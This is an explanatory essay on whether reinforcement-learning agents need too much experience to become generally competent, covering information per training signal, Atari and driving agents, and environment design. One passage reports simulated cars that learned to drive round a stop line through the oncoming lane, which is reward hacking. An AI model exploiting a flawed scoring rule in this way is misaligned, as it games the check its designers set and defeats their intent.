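# Is a generally competent agent too data-hungry to train? Reinforcement learning, evolved priors and the case for non-agentic models coming first

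## The question and the argument behind it

People who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about whether the first systems to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution will be agents, which act to bring something about, or models that predict and answer questions but pursue no goals. One argument for expecting the models first starts from how slowly machines learn by trial and error. Driving is a convenient example.

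The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen trained two small neural networks to drive on a simulated map of Tartu, Estonia, without any human driving to copy. One network trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving and the other on 57 years. Neither learned to drive well, and they scored about 30 points on a standard set of simulated test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, an earlier and larger system that also learned from simulated traffic.

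This gap may mean that an agent able to cope with people and the physical world would need more experience than anyone could give it. Or the comparison may be unfair, because the teenager did not start from nothing.

### The basic concepts

An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about a result, and observes the effects of those actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action based on what it observes. In the Tartu experiment, the policy is a network with roughly 600,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Every tenth of a second, it receives the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, along with 200 pieces of road, and picks one of seven accelerations and one of thirteen steering angles.

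The reward is the score that the agent's behaviour earns. Sisask and colleagues gave a quarter of a point for reaching a waypoint and deducted points for collisions, with larger deductions at higher speeds. An episode is one attempt at a task, from first action to final score. Theirs lasted 20 to 40 seconds.

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system acts, receives a score, and undergoes an adjustment that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* explains the loop, the system assigns a probability to each available action, takes one, and the training then shifts the probabilities towards actions that bring more reward. Training from scratch means doing this from random parameters, with no earlier training on human data. The beginning is not impressive. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which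 used the same general method, the agents at first moved at random and crashed often. ("Self-play" means that copies of the same policy control the other cars too.)

A training environment comprises the task, the world in which it takes place and the scoring rule. A talk at the AI Engineer conference (2025) similarly defined an environment as tasks, rewards and a harness, the software through which a model acts. The scoring rule is as easy to get wrong as the world. In the simulated Tartu, a car lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to go round it through the oncoming lane.

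In pretraining, by contrast, a model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of existing data, mostly text. It doesn't take actions or wait for results, because the data already contains the next word to check each prediction against. A non-agentic model is one that predicts or answers when asked and does not itself pursue results over many steps.

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It depends heavily on the prior, which is whatever the learner brings to a task before any experience of it. A network with random parameters brings very little. A teenager learning to drive brings an evolved prior, inherited through genes, and about sixteen years of seeing, moving and judging distances. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a LessWrong post, applies a machine learning term to this, describing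 people as "fine-tuned" on driving after years of learning other things. A pretrained model also has a prior, which comes from what people have written.

Transformative capability is the ability to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition doesn't require a system to be good at everything or to be an agent, and much of the argument depends on this.

### Why the question arose

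In the 2010s many researchers expected general AI to come out of simulated worlds. Shunyu Yao's *The Second Half* (2025) describes OpenAI's plan for getting there. The company built Gym, a standard collection of games and other environments for reinforcement learning, and then World of Bits and Universe, two projects meant to turn the internet or the whole computer into a game. The idea was that if every digital task were an environment, a good enough learning algorithm could master them all. The plan produced agents that played the video game Dota and controlled a robotic hand. By Yao's account, it never came close to producing agents that could use a computer or navigate the web, and agents that worked in one domain did not transfer their skills to another.

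Some researchers disagreed at the time. According to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake at NeurIPS in 2016, with predictive learning as the bulk of the cake and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top.

Then the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) acquired a wide range of abilities from predicting text, without having acted in any world. Yao took this to show that the earlier agents had lacked a prior, which pretraining on language could supply.

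Richard Ngo offered another explanation in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), where "AGI" means artificial general intelligence. He suspected that the environments themselves were a large part of the difficulty, because few of them may reward general intelligence rather than a narrow trick. A commenter under the post disagreed, writing that nobody had failed at the board game Go for lack of a good simulator, and that Universe had not failed for lack of tasks. Ngo replied that his claim was mainly about the coming decades and was much weaker when applied to 2020. The disappointing decade might therefore have been due to missing priors, poor environments or weak learning methods, and each diagnosis suggests building something quite different next.

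Some researchers still hold the older expectation. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) argues for removing human priors step by step and letting intelligence emerge from interaction with a "Big World", orders of magnitude more complex than the agent. It proposes the screen of a mobile phone, with all its apps, as a practical stand-in for such a world.

### The argument in five premises

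The case for expecting non-agentic models first runs as follows.

1. General competence requires learning from interaction.
2. Interaction teaches little per unit of time and computation.
3. Environments rich enough to teach general competence, above all those containing people, are prohibitively complex to simulate.
4. Animals, which learn quickly, are no counterexample, because evolution supplied their priors.
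5. Non-agentic models avoid the problem by learning from data that already exist.

Therefore non-agentic models could become transformative before generally competent agents do.

In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo described generality in several ways: coping with a wide range of environments, picking up a new task from a couple of demonstrations, and acting coherently over days, weeks or months. He thought these belonged together because memorised rules of thumb are not enough for any of them. The reason for tying general competence to interaction is that an agent's own actions create the situations it must deal with next. Written records of what other people did and what happened to them seldom show what would have followed from the reader's own mistake.

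*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) approaches the same premise through the weaknesses of language models. In its experiments, the leading models of the day struggled with simple tasks such as sorting and printing in obscure programming languages, though they could easily do them in Python or Java. OpenAI's o1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning after pretraining, did best, but it also did worse than in the familiar languages.

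The simplest reason to expect slow learning from interaction is that a long attempt may produce only a single pass-or-fail result. As Toby Ord explains in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, such a result carries at most one bit of information. If the model had to generate more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to get it, the model gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. The result carries even less information when failure is almost certain beforehand, as it usually is for an agent that starts from random parameters. Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model feedback on a prediction at every token.

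The premise about simulation is easiest to see in what a successful simulator leaves out. The pedestrians in the Tartu simulation are small boxes that follow fixed paths. The other drivers differ mainly because Sisask and colleagues gave them different vehicles and randomly varied the weights in their rewards, so that some put avoiding collisions above everything else and others give it little weight. This world is reasonable for learning lane-keeping but would be useless for learning to negotiate a contract or calm an angry customer. Ngo similarly expected flexible interactions with objects to be very hard to simulate, and noted that even the best video games were far from supporting them. Simulating people is also awkwardly circular, because a simulated person realistic enough to teach an agent about real ones would already have much of the competence that the agent is supposed to acquire.

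The premise about animals is meant to answer an objection to the others, which is that fast learning from interaction must be possible because a foal walks within hours of birth. The reply is that the foal's ability may come mostly from evolution. If so, the learning behind it includes the generations before the foal, and a machine that starts from random parameters would have to make up for all of it. Even if this reply succeeds, it only removes a reason for optimism and doesn't show that machines must learn slowly.

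Non-agentic models learn inefficiently, so the last premise rests on the availability of their training data. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood, whereas developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. But that text already exists. People produced it for their own purposes, and developers can use it without building an environment or waiting for an outcome.

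If general competence requires interaction, models without interaction will lack general competence. The conclusion that they could still be transformative therefore depends on a further assumption, that a system can change the economy while remaining incompetent at many things people do. Eric Drexler defends something close to this in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that automating research and development is the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI, and that this path does not rely on generally intelligent agents.

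The comparison is clearest between a purely non-agentic model and an agent trained from scratch, but a developer can also turn a pretrained model into an agent through reinforcement learning. If pretraining can do for such an agent some of what evolution did for the foal, then the existing data help agents too, and the non-agentic models' head start might be short.

### Data, computation and calendar time

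"Too data-hungry to train" can mean at least three things: that learning needs too much experience, too much computation, or too many months or years. These are easy to confuse. The commenter who disagreed with Ngo wrote that in reinforcement learning "of course compute=data". This is partly true where a simulator generates the experience, because more computation then produces more of it. But the amount of computation needed varies enormously, and some experience can't be generated by any amount of computation.

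The 630 years of driving is vastly more data than the teenager's 20 hours, but the computation was modest. Sisask and colleagues simulated all of it in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor by running 16,384 copies of the simulation at once. Their other network trained on the same hardware for about the same time, but it ran more slowly and so saw only 57 years of driving. It still completed 84 per cent of the test routes on average, against 56 per cent for the network with more experience, although it broke more rules and the overall scores were nearly equal. Within one experiment, the amount of data therefore differed by more than a factor of ten while the amount of computation stayed about the same.

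An agent that needs a lot of training data doesn't have to be too expensive to build. Patel regards poor sample efficiency as the central weakness of current AI, but points out that a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions of use.

Computation can be the obstacle even when experience is plentiful. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) studies cars that drive from images rather than from a list of objects. The simulator supplies images quickly enough, but the policy is now a much heavier network that must be run and then updated at every step. The paper calls direct reinforcement learning in this setting "prohibitively sample-inefficient", but the cause it gives is the computation needed for those passes through the network, rather than a shortage of data. To reduce that computation, a teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning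 from the list of objects, which takes little compute to process, and a second network then learns to imitate the teacher from images.

To illustrate the complaint about time, suppose an agent could learn to found companies in a hundred attempts. This is a generous assumption, since a hundred episodes is almost no data by the standards of reinforcement learning, and the computation would be trivial. But if each company takes six months to succeed or fail, a hundred in succession take fifty years. Faster chips would not help, because customers would not respond any sooner. Running many companies at once would shorten the wait, but the agent would have to found them all before learning from the first. A simulator could reduce the fifty years to a few hours, but only if someone could build one with believable customers, employees and competitors.

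## How much experience learning by trial and error needs

One way to test the premise that agents learn little from interaction is to calculate the most information a training signal could provide to any agent. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### Bits per token

In a 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord first estimates how much information a model gains from each token in pretraining. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Identifying one of them if all are equally likely takes log₂(100,000) bits, so a model that knows nothing about language gains at most about 16 bits from seeing the next token. Once it has learned how common each token is, this falls to about 11. A model that has already read trillions of tokens can usually make a good guess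 from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that it then gains about 3 bits from the next token. He uses this figure for most of training.

Ord checks this against GPT-4's storage. Its roughly 10¹² parameters occupy about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. The match depends on assuming that each parameter can store about 30 bits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a very small language model to memorise random text and found that it could hold about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only about 0.4 bits per token of its training data, which is still thousands of times more than reinforcement learning offers on long tasks.

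Ord takes his episode lengths for reinforcement learning from published models. The first version of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, which is where Ord gets his figure of less than 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that involve acting over many steps take even more tokens. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's o3 read and write a total of about 16 million tokens per task, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens in an episode of this kind. On a pass-or-fail task, those tokens would yield at most one bit, compared with about 3 million bits from the same number of tokens in pretraining.

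Ord warns that these figures are upper limits, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning. A score with many possible values could convey more than one bit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Information also differs in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth very little. He accepts that the argument may therefore be much weaker than it first seems, but he still expects a ratio of around a million to matter in practice.

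Ord guesses that this shortage of information mainly limits the breadth of what a system learns. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, hoped that its agents for Atari video games would carry skills from one game to the next, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go program could beat any human player but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that the developers never had in mind. If Ord is right, reinforcement learning can take a system beyond human ability at whatever it practises but teaches it little about anything else, which would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted general competence from it.

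### The effect of the pass rate

The length of an episode is only half of the calculation. The information a system gains per unit of computation is

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation and a sample is whatever receives one piece of feedback: a token in pretraining, or a whole episode in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. Long episodes reduce the number of samples per FLOP. The number of bits per sample depends on how likely the learner already was to get the answer right.

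To keep things simple, suppose that the answer is one token long and that the learner gives the correct token a probability of p, which is then also its pass rate. In supervised learning, the family of methods to which pretraining belongs, the learner sees the correct answer and gains −log₂(p) bits. The more the answer surprises it, the more it learns. With a pass-or-fail reward, it finds out only whether its own answer was right. The average information in this verdict is the binary entropy,

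H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which peaks at one bit when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as success or failure becomes certain.

| Probability of the correct answer, p | Bits from seeing the correct answer, −log₂(p) | Average bits from a pass-or-fail verdict, H(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | about 0.0002 |

The bottom row roughly describes an untrained language model. A trainer using trial and error to teach it that the capital of France is Paris would have to reject one random token after another, and the model would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95 per cent chance of producing the right one at least once. Learning would also be very uneven, with long stretches of almost no progress and then a sudden large correction.

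This comparison has a flaw, which is easiest to see when only two answers are possible. A learner told that "yes" is wrong knows that the answer is "no", so it learns as much from the verdict as it would from the correct answer. Yet at p = 0.01 the table gives 6.6 bits for the correct answer and 0.08 for the verdict. The figures differ because −log₂(p) measures what the learner gains when an answer to which it gave probability p turns out to be correct, whereas H(p) is the average gain over success and failure, weighted by how likely the learner thought each was. A learner that is 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer gains 6.6 bits from discovering its mistake under either method. The mismatch also produces an impossible result at high pass rates. At p = 0.9 the formulas give 0.15 bits for the correct answer and 0.47 for the verdict, even though anyone who knows the correct answer can work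 out the verdict.

A fair comparison averages the information from both signals over the learner's own uncertainty. If three possible answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the correct one gives 1.49 bits on average, and learning whether a guess is right gives 0.91. With 100,000 equally likely answers, the averages are 16.6 and 0.0002, the same as in the table. So trial and error is uninformative when a failure leaves many alternatives open, which a low pass rate usually indicates. Averaging this way removes any apparent advantage of reward at high pass rates, and it matters a lot for yes-or-no questions. It changes little for an agent whose task takes thousands of actions, because such a task can go wrong in so many ways.

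Part of the experiment by Tan and colleagues resembles the case in the middle row of the table. They took a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters and trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. The training questions were about invented personnel records. Most questions contained their own answers, but a few asked for a random two-digit code (6.6 bits) that the model could learn only from training. With supervised learning, the adapter stored an average of 5.4 bits of each code that appeared four times in the training data, and almost all of those that appeared 16 times. With reinforcement learning it stored none, even when a code appeared 64 times and the model made 1,536 attempts at it, of which at most ten were correct.

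The untrained model gave the correct code a probability of about 0.2 per cent. By the entropy formula, 1,536 attempts at that pass rate could convey up to about 29 bits, several times what the code contains, but reinforcement learning still failed to teach the model the code. On three-digit addition, which the model could already do 77 per cent of the time, both kinds of training brought it to about 94 per cent, although the adapter that learned from reward stored only about a third as much information about the particular examples. This was one small model on artificial tasks, but the results closely fit the calculation. Reward can make a common answer more common, but it does very little for an answer that the model hardly ever gives.

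### Agents trained from scratch

An agent that starts from random parameters rarely succeeds at first. The best-known early example is DQN (Deep Q-Network), which DeepMind introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It learned to play seven games for the Atari 2600 home console directly from the screen images, using the same network design and learning algorithm for each game. A later version played 49 games in 2015, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes DeepMind's scoring scale, on which random play was 0 per cent and a professional games tester's score was 100 per cent. DQN scored above 75 per cent on 29 of the 49 games.

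The agent trained on 200 million frames of each game. At 60 frames per second, this is about 926 hours, or more than 38 days of continuous play. The human tester practised each game for about two hours.

As with the simulated driving, generating this much experience need not take long. Daley and Amato ran a 200-million-frame Atari experiment in nine hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor, about a hundred times faster than a person could play (*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, 2021). Repeating the experiment across the whole set of games was still expensive for researchers without large computers.

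Even after 926 hours of play, DQN scored no better than random on some games, including Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, the player has to climb down ladders, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points. An agent pressing buttons at random almost never does this, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. According to *Learning to Play*, no agent succeeded across 57 Atari games, including the difficult ones, until 2020.

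Strategy games took much more experience. The version of DeepMind's AlphaStar that beat two professional StarCraft II players trained each of its agents on up to 200 years of play. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, so it isn't a clean example of training from scratch. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, started from random parameters. By the time it beat the world champions in 2019, it had played about 45,000 years of games against itself, which OpenAI fitted into ten months by running an enormous number of games in parallel.

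These totals show how much experience one generation of methods used when simulated experience was easy to generate, not that learning from scratch needs years of it. Later researchers deliberately limited the experience their agents got. The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent 100,000 actions per game, each lasting four frames, or just under two hours of play. That is 1/500 of what DQN had and about as much as the human tester had. EfficientZero, from 2021, outscored the tester on the median game of the benchmark's 26. BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), from 2023, also reached roughly human level, on a measure that ignores the best and worst quarters of the results.

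EfficientZero learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, and uses it to try out moves before making them. It can learn from every frame, whether or not it scores, by comparing what it predicted with what happened. BBF, which doesn't plan ahead in this way, uses a larger network than earlier agents of its type and trains on each piece of experience many times. It also periodically resets part of the network so that it doesn't stay stuck with what it learned in its first few minutes. Both agents use far more computation per frame than DQN did.

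This is the best evidence against a strong version of the premise. The limit of one bit per episode applies to a pass-or-fail reward, but an agent receives much more information than its reward. Similarly, the founder of a failed company learns not only that it failed but also which customers left and what they complained about. An agent that learns to predict its surroundings can use this kind of information, and EfficientZero shows that doing so can greatly reduce the amount of experience an agent needs.

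It's less clear how far this extends beyond Atari. The games are small worlds with simple rules, most of them award points often, and the benchmark's 26 games don't include Montezuma's Revenge. Two hours is also enough to see most of what happens in Pong, whereas seeing most of what happens in a hospital would take longer.

### Why a few bits can be enough after pretraining

Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models has been far more successful than the bits-per-token calculation suggests. Large improvements often appear within tens to thousands of training steps, and pretraining achieves nothing comparable in so few. But each step can include many attempts. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that each step in training DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 512 attempts, and the whole run of 10,400 steps used 5.3 million. At one bit per attempt, R1-Zero received at most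 5.3 million bits from its rewards, or about 660 kilobytes.

The most plausible explanation is that reward provides few bits of information, but those bits bear directly on the objective. Most of the tokens that a model learns to predict in pretraining have nothing to do with whether it can finish a particular task, whereas a reward for solving equations depends only on whether it solves them. But a few relevant bits can be enough only if the model is already close to the desired behaviour. It has to know the language and the mathematics, and to produce a good solution some of the time, so that training only needs to make good solutions more frequent. Nobody could teach a model English through such rewards, because learning English takes far more bits than they contain.

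If this is right, the changes that reinforcement learning makes should fit into very little space. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which provides at most 320,000 bits. Training only an adapter with 3 million parameters, the smallest the lab's method allows, worked as well as training the whole model.

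Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They changed only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total, in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 91 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. With supervised learning and the same 13 numbers, it solved 83 per cent. The size of the improvement is unclear, because the paper's text gives the model's original score as 76 per cent and its results table gives 88.2. The average over six mathematics tests, most of them harder, is more informative. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent when 13 numbers were trained, and to 55.2 per cent in an earlier experiment that trained all 7.6 billion parameters. Training 13 numbers therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

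Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold much mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. Some of it may have been very narrow, since Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models saw similar problems during pretraining.

They also suggest why a sparse signal can work so well. Each new attempt at a problem differs from the last in many irrelevant ways, such as wording and layout. Over many attempts these differences cancel out, while whatever tends to produce correct answers keeps earning rewards. A worked solution in supervised learning doesn't indicate which parts matter, so the model has to learn the irrelevant details as well. The experiments may overstate this disadvantage, since their solutions came from someone else and a model might find its own successful solutions easier to learn from.

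These experiments help to explain why developers can turn pretrained models into agents with so little feedback. The explanation doesn't apply to agents that start from random parameters. The network that learned to drive in Tartu, for example, had no existing driving ability for the reward to strengthen. DQN had to learn from reward both how to interpret a screen and how to play, which helps to explain why it needed 926 hours when a person needed two.

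### Getting more from each attempt

The calculation assumed that feedback comes only once, at the end of each episode. Researchers have found several ways to improve on this, some of them decades old.

A value function is an estimate, made during a task, of how well the task will end. During training, the learner compares its estimates before and after each action. If the estimate suddenly falls, the action was probably a mistake, and the learner can correct it without waiting for the end. DQN worked in this way. For each possible movement of the joystick, it predicted how much reward would follow, and it then adjusted the prediction towards the reward it actually received plus its own prediction from the next screen. It also kept a store of past experience and trained on random selections from it. When the researchers switched this off, as Google Research reports, performance deteriorated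 severely. (Some researchers think that emotions serve people as a value function.)

But the value function must itself be learned from the same rewards as the rest of the agent. Before the first success it has little to learn from, and afterwards a wrong estimate can mislead the agent at every step. Many developers of language models leave out the value function. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, instead has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each score with the group's average.

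The simplest improvement is to give partial credit. The cars in Tartu could learn from reaching waypoints, without having to complete a whole route. Good intermediate steps are harder to define for a mathematical proof or a computer program. DeepSeek tried scoring the individual steps of R1's reasoning and couldn't make it work well.

A stronger model can provide the intermediate scores, if one exists. In on-policy distillation, a student model attempts a problem and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where the player finds out only at the end whether she has won. In one example, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher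 penalises the words that lead to the error but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the words before it.

Thinking Machines Lab reports that the developers of Qwen3 spent 17,920 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning to bring a model with 8 billion parameters to 67.6 per cent on AIME. With on-policy distillation, they reached 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variant of the method needs between 6.7 and 12 times fewer samples than recent forms of reinforcement learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also calls this kind of dense feedback a practically efficient alternative.

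But the denser signal is also less accurate. A teacher may penalise a word because it would have phrased things differently. In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, nrehiew points out that this adds noise and bias that a simple check of the final answer avoids. More importantly, the method needs a teacher. Once one model has an ability, the method can pass it to others with little compute, but the 1,800 hours don't include the teacher's own training. The method can't train the first generally competent agent unless something else can already judge that agent's actions.

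Self-play also helps, because an agent playing a copy of itself wins about half its games, so each result carries close to one bit however good the agent becomes. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by self-play, got much more than one bit from each game. It searched ahead from every position and trained its network to match the move probabilities that the search produced, which gave it a detailed target for every move as well as the final result. These benefits depend on a game with a winner and rules that a computer can search through. The cars in Tartu also trained among copies of themselves, but driving has no winner, and nothing kept their pass rate near a half.

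A curriculum, which orders tasks from easy to hard, can keep the pass rate in the useful range when there is no opponent. Pretraining has a similar effect by moving a model from almost certain failure to occasional success before reinforcement learning begins. Ord notes that attempts become uninformative again once the agent nearly always succeeds. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time gains only 0.08 bits from an average attempt, the same as one that fails 99 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it gains about 0.01. Many practical uses require this level of reliability, so the last few mistakes may take a lot of experience to remove, unless the developer can find or construct cases where the agent still fails.

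### Whether more computation can make up for it

Developers could also accept the inefficiency and pay for more training, but Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that this becomes impractical quite soon. He compares training with inference, the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, using two graphs of AIME scores that OpenAI published when it released o1. With 100 times more inference, the model's score rose from about 20 to about 80 per cent. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33 to about 66 per cent. Each tenfold increase in training therefore raised the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so going from 20 to 80 per cent by training alone would take about 10,000 times more computation.

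A later graph for o3 fits this, showing a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent as training increased 10,000-fold. Each jump between generations of GPT models came from about 100 times more pretraining. Ord estimates that matching one of these jumps would require a million times more reinforcement learning.

The early gains still added little to the total cost of training, because developers had been using so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, using ten times more of it raises the total by less than a tenth. Once the two cost the same, using ten times more makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord cites a chart from xAI suggesting that the two costs were already equal for Grok 4 by July 2025, and he expected other leading developers to reach the same point soon.

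Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. The figure rests on slopes read from a few points on one company's graphs, and the slope isn't a fixed property of reinforcement learning. In one study, an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although with much less computation than OpenAI used. If the slope doubled, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold, and training would do as well as inference. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make its reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost, and that better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably made it more efficient since o1 and o3.

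Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, and that every user then pays for the extra length. But the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

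Ord presents the poor scaling as consistent with the small number of bits per token, but that alone can't explain it. Suppose a model's score rises by the same amount every time its training computation increases tenfold. If reinforcement learning extracts 10,000 times less information from each operation, it will need 10,000 times more computation to reach any given score. On a logarithmic graph, this moves the whole line to the right without changing its slope. The line becomes flatter only if training grows less efficient as it goes on.

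Longer episodes could have this effect. During DeepSeek's training of R1, the average response grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the length of an attempt increases in proportion to the number of attempts already made, total computation grows with the square of that number. 100 times more computation then allows only ten times more attempts, which alone would halve the slope. A developer can prevent this by limiting the length of responses, which does little harm on short mathematics problems. But a task that takes a person a month requires long attempts, and a strict limit would exclude the experience that the agent is supposed to learn from.

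## Which environments produce general competence

An agent will learn only a narrow trick if that is enough to earn the reward, however efficiently it learns. So the claim that rich environments are too complex to simulate depends on how rich they need to be. Developers don't need to simulate something as complex as a hospital if almost any varied collection of tasks leads to general competence, but if only a few very particular environments do, they could have plenty of computation and no suitable environment to train agents in.

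### Easy paths and hard paths

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Richard Ngo considers a network that would be generally intelligent with the right parameter values. He asks how much better the generally intelligent versions of the network would score in its training environment than all the other versions, and how easily training there could find one of them.

We can picture the possible settings of a network's parameters as a landscape, where each point is one setting and its height is how badly the network performs. Training starts at a random point and takes small steps downhill. The lowest point may be a generally intelligent network, but training can end in a nearer hollow, where every small step leads back up.

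Suppose developers reward an agent for settling complaints from simulated customers. An agent that understood people and the business would probably score best. But an agent that refunds everybody already scores quite well, and the easiest way to improve on it is a slightly better rule about whom to refund. So although this environment rewards general intelligence, training in it will probably produce an agent that is only very good at deciding whom to refund.

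Ngo's easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments, generally intelligent networks dramatically outperform others and training has an easy route to them. His hard paths hypothesis is that environments which straightforwardly push training towards general intelligence are rare, even among complex environments with many separate tasks. Most training would then get stuck at narrow skills unless the designers found the right special features, perhaps competition among many agents or a particular kind of human feedback. In a comment on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Rohin Shah pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence were the best strategy in most environments. Training would still miss it if the steepest route of improvement led to something else.

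Both hypotheses depend on the training method. A perfect optimiser would find the lowest point of the loss landscape, whatever its shape. Ngo assumes methods like today's, which reduce the loss in small steps, and networks with little knowledge built into their design, so they learn mainly from the environment.

Ngo takes the hard paths hypothesis seriously partly because of the history of AI. Chess, Go and StarCraft can all be played well without general intelligence, although researchers once thought chess would require it. In each case, training produced an agent that excelled at the game but was useless for anything else. Ngo also points out that training can only reward performance on the tasks it contains, and nobody has a principled way to reward an agent for being good at very different tasks that it has never seen. Developers can add more tasks, but nowhere near all the ones they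 would like a general agent to handle. They can also use regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data, but nobody knows whether that leads to the kind of generality that lets people do mathematics, which their ancestors never evolved to do.

Gwern, a writer on machine learning, commented that nobody had failed at Go for lack of a simulator. He thought researchers already had far more environments than they could solve. His example was Procgen, a set of games whose levels are generated by a program. Agents performed poorly on it, and he thought more varied levels would not have helped. He found it hard to imagine researchers having so much computation that their main problem was thinking of tasks. Ngo replied by asking whether researchers would know what to train on to get much closer to general intelligence if they suddenly had 10,000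 times more computation and algorithms from ten years in the future. If not, he argued, environments will become the obstacle unless somebody works on them first. As an example of something better to train on, he suggested GPT-3's training text, annotated to mark good and bad reasoning.

Gwern was probably right about 2020, since later methods beat the difficult Atari games without any change to the games. But that doesn't answer Ngo's question, because an agent that masters every Atari game may not be good at anything else.

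### What human evolution can and can't tell us

The obvious objection to the hard paths hypothesis is that humans evolved general intelligence in an environment that nobody designed to produce it, which suggests that such environments aren't very unusual.

Ngo replies that this evidence is subject to a selection effect. Only generally intelligent beings ask where general intelligence comes from, so whoever asks will find that their own ancestral environment was sufficient to produce it. They would find this whether nearly every world with life produced such beings or only one in a trillion did. Our existence therefore proves that a suitable environment is possible, but not that such environments are common.

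To estimate how common they are, he proposes a thought experiment. Suppose another species had as many neurons as a human, in a brain that weighed no more than its old one and needed no energy. Suppose also that people stayed away and that only the animals' brains evolved, not their bodies, for a hundred million years or so. How many species would end up able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws?

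Ngo expects almost all of them to gain some narrow abilities useful in their surroundings, and most to stop there. Solitary animals would have little use for language. Others couldn't handle complex tools, or would soon become so good at exploiting other animals that more intelligence wouldn't help them. Humans had large groups, cooked meat, dexterous fingers, long childhoods and a need to coordinate during hunts. If many of these conditions were needed together, anyone designing an environment would have to reproduce them without a complete list, since Ngo thinks we understand human evolution too poorly to write one.

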